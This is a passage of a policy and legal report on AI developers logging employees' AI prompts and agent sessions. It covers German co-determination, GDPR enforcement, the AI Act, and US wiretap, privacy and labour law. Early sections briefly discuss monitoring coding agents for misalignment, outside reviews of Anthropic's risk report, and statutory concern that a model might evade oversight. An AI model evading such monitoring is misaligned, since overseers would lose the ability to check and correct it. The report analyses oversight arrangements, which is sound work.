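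Searching for both in one system makes some sense, because an incident like the deleted jobs may be the fault of the person or the agent, and investigators need a record of what each did to decide. But as at OpenAI, wary staff may move their work to where it isn't logged. The quoted description of Anthropic's plan includes no rule on who may open an employee's sessions.

### Who checks the account

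Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic itself. METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk of an AI acting against its developer's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and explain that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the argument follows from the stated facts, but not whether the monitoring works as Anthropic describes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

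Anthropic also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check the section, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. After a 24-minute review, it judged the section largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had cut an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative. It also noted its own conflict of interest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of these reports but, according to The Next Web, has not done so.

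The accounts of incidents are the most believable part of the reports, because a company gains little by inventing an eleven-month failure. Readers can't tell from these accounts how many similar failures Anthropic has missed or left out.

### What outside standards require

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, level 3 organised cybercrime and insiders, level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. Anthropic's protections are aimed at organised cybercrime but don't cover many insiders, so the company appears to fall short of level 3 as a whole. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends level 4 for the industry.

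RAND's levels are not legally binding. They concern who can reach the weights and how, so they mainly call for records of access to the weights and the systems around them. A company could keep excellent records of that kind without storing any of the prompts its staff typed into a chatbot.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to name the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. It lists measures such as background checks on employees and contractors with potential access to unreleased model weights, training on insider threats, and monitoring of access to stored copies of the weights. Companies may use other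 measures that achieve the same aims.

Those background checks would probably not have applied to Anthropic's 50,000 contractors, who could talk to the models but had no access to the weights. The code's insider measures mainly concern weights. A contractor can misuse a model, or collect its answers to train another one, without access to its weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework. Among other things, it must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they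 set. Anthropic handles these duties in separate documents, so its risk reports are not its filings under the law.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee taking a training method to a competitor would not count, however much the company lost. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now closely follows SB 53 on internal use.

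None of these standards explicitly requires a developer to log what its staff type into AI assistants, but they are hard to meet without such logs. A company that has to assess whether its models evade oversight during internal use needs some record of that use, most obviously its coding agents' sessions. Ordinary chatbot questions are less relevant to the purpose of these rules, so a developer could reasonably leave them out. Anthropic's sampling roughly follows this pattern, with the heaviest review for agents that can take consequential actions and the lightest for everything else.

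In 2026, Oscar Delaney and co-authors proposed a common report format that would satisfy the European code and both American laws. Developers would describe the means, motive and opportunity for two threats, misbehaving AI systems and human insiders. Anthropic's reports cover the first at length and the second briefly, so this format would require the company to write much more about insiders. A developer would find it hard to explain an insider's opportunity without stating how much of its staff's AI use it logs, how much it reviews, and which groups' use it neither logs nor reviews.

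The proposal does not bind anyone, and a full public answer would show a dishonest employee where to work unseen. Anthropic already gives some outside reviewers a fuller version of its reports than it publishes. A regulator could likewise ask for the detailed coverage figures in confidence and let the company publish a rounded figure.

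## The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling and European limits on monitoring staff

The rules for AI developers give them reasons to record how their staff use AI, but European labour and privacy law limits those records. In Germany, an employer often needs its employees' agreement before it can log prompts. In the best-known German ruling on ChatGPT at work, the employer won because it kept no logs.

### The case in Hamburg

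Fingerle and Schubert (2024), two German lawyers, describe a global manufacturer of medical technology that let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools for their work. Use was voluntary. Staff opened private accounts through their web browsers and paid any costs themselves, and the company installed nothing on their computers. The company encouraged them to use generative AI in guidelines on its intranet, but it did not know who had an account, when they used it or what they typed.

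On 18 December 2023 the works council, the elected body that represents employees, told the company to block these tools and forbid their use until they had signed a works agreement on AI. A works agreement is a contract between an employer and its works council that binds the whole workforce. The council also wanted the guidelines taken off the intranet. It then asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction, which the court refused on 16 January 2024.

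The council relied on section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, which lists subjects on which an employer can't act without the works council's consent, as Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council's arguments covered three of these subjects, conduct, monitoring and health, though summaries of the case tend to concentrate on the first two.

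The item on conduct covers rules about order and behaviour at work, such as a dress code. The court held that the AI guidelines concerned how employees do their jobs, which an employer may decide alone. The council therefore had no right to have them removed.

The Act's item on monitoring covers technical devices "intended to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, as the Bundestag's research service quotes it. The court found that any data collection, and any pressure staff felt from it, came from suppliers such as OpenAI. The employer had no access to the data, so it was not monitoring anyone. The web browser did record which sites staff visited, but the company already had a works agreement covering the browser. The law firm SKW Schwarz adds that the browser, not ChatGPT, creates these records.

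The health argument failed because the council had not described any specific risk to employees from using AI. According to the law firm Littler, section 90 of the Act still gave the council a right to information about the company's plans, but not a right to veto them.

The ruling has limited authority because it came from a court of first instance in summary proceedings, where courts decide quickly on limited evidence. The law firm Baker Tilly also notes that the court rejected the motion partly as unfounded and partly as inadmissible. Schulke and Papke warn in *Germany* that other courts may disagree. Since then, no higher German court appears to have ruled on staff use of AI assistants.

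### When a system is suited to monitoring

Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has for decades read "intended to monitor" as meaning objectively suited to monitoring. If a system can record what an identifiable employee does, the works council therefore has a say, even if the employer keeps prompt logs only for security and does not intend to monitor anyone.

The test covers even ordinary software. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied it to a spreadsheet of attendance records and refused to exempt trivial systems. In 2016 the court had applied it to a company's Facebook page because visitors could post comments there about individual employees. Facebook stored those comments, so an employer can fall under the test even when an outside supplier holds the data. But that company had set up the page itself and could read the comments, whereas the Hamburg employer had not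 set up ChatGPT and could not read what its staff typed into it.

Company accounts for an AI assistant are much closer to the Facebook page, because an administrator of ChatGPT Enterprise can retrieve staff conversations. Both pairs of lawyers expected a court to judge such accounts differently from private ones. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, concludes that the rule covers any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible, and treats Hamburg as the exception. On that reading, an employer that buys company accounts would need the council's agreement even if it promised never to open the logs.

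Some assistants create such records in normal use. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of the meeting minutes Microsoft's Copilot writes, which show who said what.

In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), the Bundesarbeitsgericht considered a company-wide Microsoft Office 365 system that let the employer check behaviour and performance centrally. The court decided that the company's central works council, not the council at each site, had to negotiate the rules. The same reasoning would probably apply to a single ChatGPT workspace for a whole company. The employer would then not have to bargain at every site, but a site with especially sensitive work may not get the stricter rules it wants.

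The table applies the Federal Labour Court's test to the main ways of restricting or logging AI use. Only the first row is supported by a ruling on AI, and the rest are inferences from the test.

| Arrangement | What the employer can learn about a person | Works council's agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts, with no new software and no monitoring of network traffic | Nothing beyond ordinary browser records | No, according to the Hamburg court |
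| A block that keeps no record of attempts | Nothing | Probably not |
| A proxy or laptop control that records visits or pasted text | Which tools someone used, and perhaps the text | Yes |
| An approved tool with company accounts | Prompts and answers | Yes |
| Automatic review of coding agents' sessions | What someone asked an agent to do | Yes |

The last row matters to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic review staff sessions mainly to check on their agents, but that purpose would make no difference under the German test. Both companies have offices in Munich. If staff at either office had elected a works council, it could insist on negotiating who may review a session and why.

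### The incentive to keep no records

HR Policy Global (2024), an association of human resources executives, presents the ruling as a way for employers to let staff use AI without negotiating. It lists four conditions: staff use private accounts, and the employer installs no software locally, does not monitor network traffic and has no contract with OpenAI for log data.

An employer that follows this advice gets the worst arrangement for security. Its staff's prompts go to personal accounts that it does not log, so it would not learn of leaks like those Samsung found in 2023.

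Private accounts also cause problems under data protection law. If an employee pastes a customer's details into a private account, the employer is usually still responsible for that data but has no contract with the supplier to protect it. In November 2023, two months before the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner advised employers to provide work accounts instead of leaving staff to open private ones. An employer in the city that followed this advice would therefore have to negotiate with its works council, which it could avoid by leaving staff to use private accounts.

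The Hamburg works council asked for ChatGPT to be blocked rather than for a better tool, and it is unclear how this would have benefited staff. The council probably wanted the block as leverage for a general agreement on AI. Negotiating also helps the employer, because staff have less reason to take their questions elsewhere if they know their representatives agreed to the limits on logging.

### What a works agreement can and cannot settle

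Employers' groups have published templates to speed up these negotiations. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), from the Bavarian business association vbw, is a model works agreement. It uses the EU AI Act's broad definition of an AI system, so a company could cover assistants, coding agents and the software that scans their logs in one document. The template leaves out senior executives because German works councils don't represent them. Executives' prompts are often the most sensitive, as the uploads by CISA's acting director showed, so an employer needs a separate rule for them.

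*KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 36% of German companies use AI, nearly twice the earlier share. Many of those companies have no works council, since one exists only where employees have elected it, so their staff rely on privacy law and the courts.

A works council can go to court if an employer starts logging without its consent. In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a council can have the unlawful situation ended but can't have its consequences undone. The employer would have to stop logging, but the council could not use this claim to reverse a warning or dismissal based on the log, which the employee would have to challenge separately.

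Whether the employer could use the log as evidence depends on how it was made. In *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023), Germany's Federal Labour Court allowed an employer, in principle, to rely on footage of deliberate misconduct from openly placed cameras in a dismissal case, even if the filming did not fully comply with data protection law. In 2017 the same court had rejected evidence from a keylogger that secretly recorded everything a web developer typed, because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it installed the program.

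A prompt log that staff know about is open, like the camera, but it collects the kind of information the keylogger did. A German court would probably consider both its openness and its contents. The employer would have a good chance in court if a disclosed log showed an engineer asking an agent to collect secret files, and a poor chance if a hidden log showed someone wasting an afternoon.

A works agreement can't lower the protection that EU law gives employees. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2024, in a case about a German employer that had tested the personnel software Workday with real staff data. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued, because the employer had passed more of his data to its parent company than the works agreement allowed. The sum is small, but an employer that broke an agreement on logs could owe a similar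 amount to everyone whose data was logged.

### Bărbulescu: six questions about a prompt log

The most detailed European guidance on reading employees' messages predates AI assistants. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages from 5 to 13 July 2007. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him.

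Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and a smaller panel of the European court found no violation by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, then found a violation by eleven votes to six. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The court awarded Bărbulescu no damages because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient. The judgment came ten years after he lost his job.

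The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on prompts, but a national court would probably treat a prompt log as an intrusion into private life and apply the six factors from Bărbulescu. An employer could argue that typing to a program is not correspondence because nobody is at the other end. Even so, the European court has already decided that information from monitoring someone's internet use is protected, and people tell AI assistants about their health, money and quarrels at work.

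Employers should tell staff what kind of monitoring they will do before it starts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the company had warned staff that it would monitor misconduct but not that it might read their messages, and Bărbulescu may have signed the notice only after the recording began. A general statement that an employer monitors its systems would be just as inadequate for a prompt log. The notice should explain that the log contains the full text of prompts and answers and, in ChatGPT Enterprise, includes chats that the employee has locked with a PIN.

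In judging the extent of monitoring, the court distinguishes between recording the flow of communications (who wrote to whom, and when) and recording their content. It also considers how much the monitoring covers, how long it lasts and how many people see the results. A permanent log of every prompt from every employee does badly on all of these factors except possibly the number of readers. If software does the first review and people open only a few sessions, fewer people read the logs, but the employer collects just as much.

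An employer needs a stronger reason to read the content of employees' communications than to record their flow. A Romanian court had mentioned the risk that staff might disclose trade secrets, but the European Court of Human Rights called this theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu exposed the company to it. Samsung, which had three leaks in under 20 days, would have had a much stronger case for logging than a firm with no leaks of its own. Even so, a past leak more easily justifies checking prompts for source code than reading the personnel department's prompts.

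A national court should ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim by less intrusive means than reading everything. An employer guarding against careless insiders often could. A control on the laptop can block the pasting of a marked document and store none of its text, and a tool like Agent Detector finds unapproved agents without looking at content. Neither helps much against a malicious insider who uses an approved tool for a purpose that looks normal, so the argument for keeping full prompts is strongest there. Even then, the employer can keep the prompts sealed until it has a specific reason to open them.

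The European Court of Human Rights considers what happened to the employee and whether the employer used the monitoring results for its declared aim. Dismissal is the most severe outcome, and Bărbulescu was dismissed for personal chatting that had not been shown to cause harm. If a company announced a log to prevent leaks and then dismissed someone for asking ChatGPT about a divorce, both the severity of the penalty and the departure from the declared aim would count against it. Samsung SDS has a database of staff conversations that can also be used to measure the return on AI spending, and it would need to declare that second use to staff covered by European law.

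The employer must not be able to open the content it monitors unless it has told staff in advance that it might. Alerts that hide employees' names, like those in Microsoft Purview, would count in an employer's favour, and so would requiring approval from someone outside the security team. Employees must also be able to ask a court to review the monitoring.

The factors guide national courts, and a company can't be sued directly in the European Court of Human Rights. They can also allow secret monitoring in serious cases. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days to catch staff who were stealing. A company that already suspects a particular engineer of selling secrets could argue for a short, hidden review of that person's prompts, but the judgment gives little support to permanently and secretly logging every employee's prompts.

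### What data protection law demands

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a prompt log whether or not the company has a works council, and four of its requirements matter most. The employer needs a lawful ground. It usually relies on its legitimate interest in security, because employees depend on their employer and can rarely refuse consent freely. It must state a specific purpose before collecting anything, and it may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must first carry out an impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how the employer will reduce them.

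Italy's Garante applied all of this to workplace logs two years after it blocked ChatGPT. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000. Of this, €25,000 was for browsing logs, which recorded every website staff visited and every failed attempt to open a blocked site, and were kept for 365 days. Another €20,000 was for email metadata, such as senders, recipients and subject lines, kept for 90 days, and €5,000 was for help-desk requests going back to 2016. At first the region had neither an impact assessment nor an agreement with the unions, which Italian law requires for tools that allow remote monitoring.

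The region argued that nobody could easily identify an employee from the browsing logs, because one supplier held the network address behind each visit, another knew which machine had that address, and a third knew whose machine it was. The region said it had never used the logs to check on an employee, and that no alert in the 12 months before the inspection had been serious enough for it to combine the three records. The authority welcomed the separation but did not think it was enough, because all three suppliers worked for the region and could combine the records on request.

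It did not order the region to stop logging. Within 90 days the region had to:

- cut the retention of identifiable browsing logs from 365 days to 90
- make the records of failed attempts anonymous
- encrypt the names linked to each machine
- restrict the data to a small number of selected people
- investigate a security alert at the level of a department first, and examine one person's computer only if that failed

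That last order would be hard to reconcile with software that scores individuals from the start, as Purview does. The Garante also found that an employer needs a union agreement for a system that stores staff's attempts to reach a forbidden site, but not for one that only blocks them. By the same reasoning, an Italian employer could block ChatGPT on its own authority but would have to negotiate before keeping a list of who had tried to open it.

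The fine was small for a regional government. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) notes that public bodies have historically paid less than companies and that a private employer would probably have been fined considerably more. The legal maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

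### How long to keep a log

The Garante normally allows employers to keep email metadata for up to 21 days without a union agreement. Prompts reveal far more than metadata, so the Garante is unlikely to allow a longer period for them without an agreement. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, which would exceed that limit.

Shorter retention makes it harder to investigate an insider. If insider incidents last 81 days on average, the figure CISA cites, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (a common simple model in which short incidents are the most frequent), the share lasting longer than a retention period of R days is:

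share = e^(−R/81)

| Days kept | Where the period comes from | Incidents longer than this |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Italian norm for email metadata without a union agreement | 77% |
| 30 | OpenAI's compliance logs | 69% |
| 90 | The Garante's limit for Lombardy's browsing logs | 33% |
| 180 | Purview's default for audit records | 11% |
| 365 | Lombardy's original practice | 1% |

The percentages are rough because the true distribution is unknown. Judging by them, keeping logs for 90 days seems a tolerable compromise. If the employer kept them for only 21 days and began looking at the end of a case, it would have lost the records of how most cases started. An employer can partly make up for a shorter period by copying the relevant records as soon as it suspects someone, which is easier to justify than keeping everyone's records for a year. The Garante also let Lombardy keep browsing logs for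 longer than 90 days once they no longer identified anyone, and such logs could still show a rise in uploads from one department.

A French case shows that how long an employer may keep monitoring data depends on what the data is for. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for how it monitored staff through the scanners they carry. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the company kept every worker's detailed productivity data for 31 days, although real-time data and weekly summaries would have been enough to help or reassign people. Two years later France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court accepted three indicators the CNIL had condemned, including one that shows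 when a scanner has been idle for more than ten minutes. The court still found it unlawful to keep the data for 31 days, because Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long.

Keeping data for 31 days was too long for managing warehouse work, but 90 days was acceptable for investigating network attacks. An employer that uses one prompt log for both security and performance reviews should expect a shorter retention limit for the reviews, and may find it hard to show that they require individual prompts at all.

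In December 2024 the CNIL also fined a smaller employer, a property company, €40,000 for continuous filming and for software that recorded when staff had not touched the keyboard or mouse for between 3 and 15 minutes (Lewis Silkin, *Property watch*, 2025). According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the software regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers. A screenshot taken while someone is using a chatbot captures the prompt, so such software can log prompts even if the employer did not plan to.

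The French data privacy authority (CNIL) fined a company €100,000 in 2025 after it hid cameras to catch staff stealing, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025). French law sometimes allows employers to monitor staff in secret, but this company could not show that its cameras were temporary and proportionate.

### The AI Act's workplace duties

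The GDPR governs the data in a log, and the EU's AI Act governs some of the software that analyzes it, with duties that depend on the software's purpose.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. Software that judges from an employee's voice whether they are angry would break it. Purview's scan of written messages for emotional outbursts probably would not, because the European Commission's guidelines treat analysis of text alone as outside the ban. Since the same date the Act has also required employers to make sure staff who use AI systems understand them well enough. The Commission proposed softening this duty in November 2025.

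The Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work, or to help decide promotions and dismissals. Software that reads prompt logs and scores employees may fall into this category, unlike an assistant that drafts letters. A supplier could argue that its product detects security threats and does not evaluate staff, but that argument is weaker if the product monitors people more closely after a poor performance review.

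An employer that uses a high-risk system must have trained people oversee it. It must also keep the system's own logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. That exception matters for monitoring systems because their logs can identify the employees they scored. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) describes the duty under Article 26(7) to inform the works council before putting a high-risk system into use. The duty applies only to high-risk systems and requires less than German co-determination, under which the council has to agree.

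The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. An employer should check the amended text before relying on the extra time. In Germany, the delay makes little difference to a company with a works council, because the council's right to a say over systems that can monitor staff does not depend on the AI Act.

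## United States law on recording what staff type into AI tools

In the United States, a private employer can usually start logging what staff type into AI tools once it has told them, whereas European employers often have to justify such a log first. No federal law covers workplace monitoring as a whole, so the limits come from wiretap, privacy, labour and whistleblower laws, most of which restrict what an employer does with its records.

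Suppose an AI developer based in San Francisco, with an office in New York, logs every prompt its staff send from company accounts. Some prompts go to its own models and others to an outside supplier's coding agent. The log stores the full text with the sender's name. Software scores the entries for signs of theft, and investigators open the sessions that score highest.

### Wiretaps and stored messages

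The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to capture other people's communications with a device, unless a court approves or one of the parties has consented beforehand. The Congressional Research Service overview *Privacy* lists penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. Victims can also sue for damages.

The developer's best defence is consent. If every employee signs a policy stating that the company records prompts and answers in full, each has consented to the recording as a party to the exchange. The company could also argue that it is itself a party when a prompt goes to its own model, since it runs the machine that receives the text, but a signed policy is safer.

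The Act also exempts telephone equipment that a customer uses in the ordinary course of its business, and equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its own, according to the official text on GovInfo, the government's online library. Employers have long relied on the first exemption to listen in on customer service calls. Logging software is not obviously telephone equipment, and a developer that runs an internal chat service may not count as a provider, so these exemptions are a weaker defence than consent.

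Employees' consent to logging does not cover the customers and other outsiders whose emails and call transcripts they paste into AI tools, and who have never seen the company's policy. Federal law requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, but roughly a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California let wiretap claims go forward against Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker. The plaintiffs argue that a bot that joins a call, sends the audio to its maker's servers and trains on it is an eavesdropper. The court has not yet decided whether they are right. Storing a transcript that an employee uploads is less directly comparable, but if the developer's own assistant joins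 meetings and feeds the log, the developer should ask everyone on the call for consent.

The Stored Communications Act, passed with the modern wiretap rules in 1986, prohibits unauthorised access to messages held on a communications service but exempts the company that provides the service. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied that exemption to the insurer Nationwide, which had searched its own server for an agent's email. The developer's searches of its own log should therefore be lawful, and its contract gives it access to the outside supplier's log.

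Employers have less freedom to read personal accounts. In 2008 a federal court in New York found that a fitness company had broken the Act by reading a former employee's private email, using login details saved on a work computer. An investigator who finds an engineer's personal ChatGPT account still open on a company laptop and reads the history would also risk breaking the Act.

### Written notice in New York

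Since May 2022 New York law has required private employers to tell staff in writing if they monitor phone calls, email or "internet access or usage". The law firm BCLP says the law covers any private employer with a place of business in the state, whatever its size. The developer must give each New York employee the notice on hiring, get a signed or electronic acknowledgement, and post the notice where staff will see it.

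Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law* describes an exception to the notice requirement for processes that manage the type or volume of email, phone or internet use, do not target a particular person, and are used only to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter qualifies and a block on ChatGPT probably does, but a log that scores named employees does not.

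The fines under New York's notice law are small, at most $500 for a first offence and $1,000 for a second (Purushotham, 2022, *New Law Requires Private Employers in New York to Notify Employees*). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

An employer can satisfy the law with a general notice that it may monitor any electronic communications at any time by any lawful means. A notice that vague would probably fail the *Bărbulescu* test in Europe. The developer still has reason to be more specific, because an employee who knows that the company keeps the text of prompts can hardly deny having consented to it.

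Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. Maine's became law without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026. It requires employers to tell job candidates about surveillance during the interview process, according to the Maine Legislature. Employers must also notify staff in writing every year, according to Gilligan, Silver and colleagues in *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*. A developer that hires remote staff in Maine would need to do both.

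### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since 2023. Littler explains that it generally applies to companies that do business in the state and either have revenue above $26.6 million or process personal data on a large scale. The developer must tell its California staff what data it collects, for what purpose and how long it keeps the data. It may keep prompts only as long as that purpose reasonably requires. Employees can ask the developer for a copy of their prompts or ask it to delete them, but it may refuse to delete prompts it needs for security.

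Regulations in force since January 2026 also require companies to assess risks. Thompson Coburn (2026) lists the triggers, which include processing sensitive personal information and drawing automated inferences in sensitive contexts such as the workplace. There, the rules cover software that infers an employee's performance, reliability or behaviour by systematically observing them, as the developer's scoring software does. The company has until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment if the logging began before 2026; otherwise, it must complete the assessment before logging begins.

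By April 2028 the developer must also send the state a summary and a statement that it did the work, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules require the developer to involve employees whose jobs include processing the data, meaning those who run the monitoring system, not those being monitored. A German works council could reject the same system.

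From January 2027 California will also regulate technology that makes significant decisions about people, including decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal, but only where it replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. The developer's system would probably fall outside the rules because its investigators read the sessions and decide what to do.

### What California passed and what it dropped

California's legislature tried to regulate software that only advises a manager. Its first attempt, SB 7, would have required employers to warn staff before using automated systems in almost any employment decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on even harmless tools, HR Dive reported.

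Newsom signed a narrower version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as a process that issues a simplified output, such as a score, to assist or replace human judgement. It excludes databases and firewalls, so the prompt log alone does not qualify as one. The scoring software qualifies once the company uses its flags to decide on discipline, even if the company bought it as a security product, according to National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026).

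The developer may not rely solely on a score to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on a score, a person must corroborate the decision, and the developer must drop the score if that person can't. The employee gets a written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation.

Requiring corroboration addresses a real danger, because even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people when malicious insiders are rare. But the corroboration can come from the same data that produced the score. If the software flags an engineer for pasting code into an assistant at midnight, a reviewer could confirm that the engineer did so, which is no evidence of theft. The developer could also argue that it did not rely "primarily" on the score, because the score only told investigators where to look and they relied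 on the prompts. Once officials show that the developer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, though, the developer has to prove that it did not rely on it primarily or that it followed the rules. It therefore needs a written record of what each reviewer checked.

A second law, AB 1883, applies from January 2027. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit the ban to faces or voices. It could therefore cover software that scans prompts for anger, as well as Microsoft Purview's scan of staff messages, which the EU's ban probably does not cover. An employer would probably invoke the exception for tools that "ensure safety", a phrase the law does not define. According to National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But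 Questions Remain*, earlier drafts also restricted tools that infer whether staff are engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union, but the legislature removed that part.

A third bill, AB 1331, was greatly narrowed before Newsom signed it in 2026. The 2025 version would have barred monitoring during off-duty hours, which could have covered an engineer who asks the company's assistant a personal question at home in the evening. That version failed in the state Senate after opposition from business groups, according to CBS News' *Your boss could be watching*. The signed version, printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), concerns monitoring in workplace bathrooms.

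### Staff who discuss their pay

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover managers or independent contractors.

If three of the developer's researchers paste their bonus letters into the company's assistant and ask it to compare them and draft a joint letter to management, the Act protects that activity. But software that looks for sensitive data could easily flag salary figures next to names, and an investigator who opened the session for that reason would learn who was organising.

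In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, issued a memo on workplace monitoring. According to National Law Review, it covered tracking staff's movements, recording their conversations and monitoring their computer activity. Abruzzo proposed presuming that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could then try to justify the monitoring. This test could clearly have applied to a log of everything staff type.

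The general counsel chooses which cases to bring, but the board decides the law, and it had not adopted the presumption when William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo and about 30 others on 14 February 2025. Mondaq reports that Cowen cited a backlog of cases.

The Act and the board's older decisions still apply. An employer may not punish protected discussion, spy on it or give staff the impression that it is spying. The developer can probably keep a routine log that it has announced and uses for security. It could not lawfully search the log for "union" or "pay rise" to find out who is organising, or start a log in response to an organising drive. In 2019 the board allowed employers to restrict work email to business use in most cases. By the same reasoning, the developer could forbid personal use of its assistant, but it could not enforce the rule only against the letter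 about bonuses.

The withdrawal mainly affects the burden of proof. Under Abruzzo's proposal, the developer would have had to justify the log, but now the researchers have to show that the developer used it against them. They can't see the investigators' searches, so they would need the developer's record of who opened which session. California law helps them a little, because it separately forbids employers to punish staff, including managers, for disclosing their own pay.

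### Whistleblowers and the search for leakers

American law protects whistleblowers according to who they are, what they report and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them or a colleague with power to investigate. According to the text published by FindLaw, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's other rules. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent such a report. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed contractors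 from this protection before the bill passed.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls California's protections narrower than New York's, which also cover some independent contractors and reports of dangers to public safety that break no rule.

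The table applies the two California laws to people at the San Francisco office.

| Who speaks, and to whom | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by section 1102.5? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger | Yes | Only if the danger involves a breach of law |
| The same researcher tells an outside safety organisation | No | No |
| The same researcher tells a reporter | No | No |
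| A product engineer tells the attorney general about a suspected breach of law | No | Yes |
| An independent contractor tells the attorney general the same thing | No | Probably not |

Suppose a news article quotes one of the developer's internal safety tests, and the company searches its records for the source, as OpenAI reportedly does. Neither law forbids the search. It turns up 30 people, and investigators read their AI sessions. One of the 30 is a safety researcher who never spoke to the reporter but used the assistant to draft a complaint to the attorney general about the same test. The company now knows about a protected report that it was not looking for.

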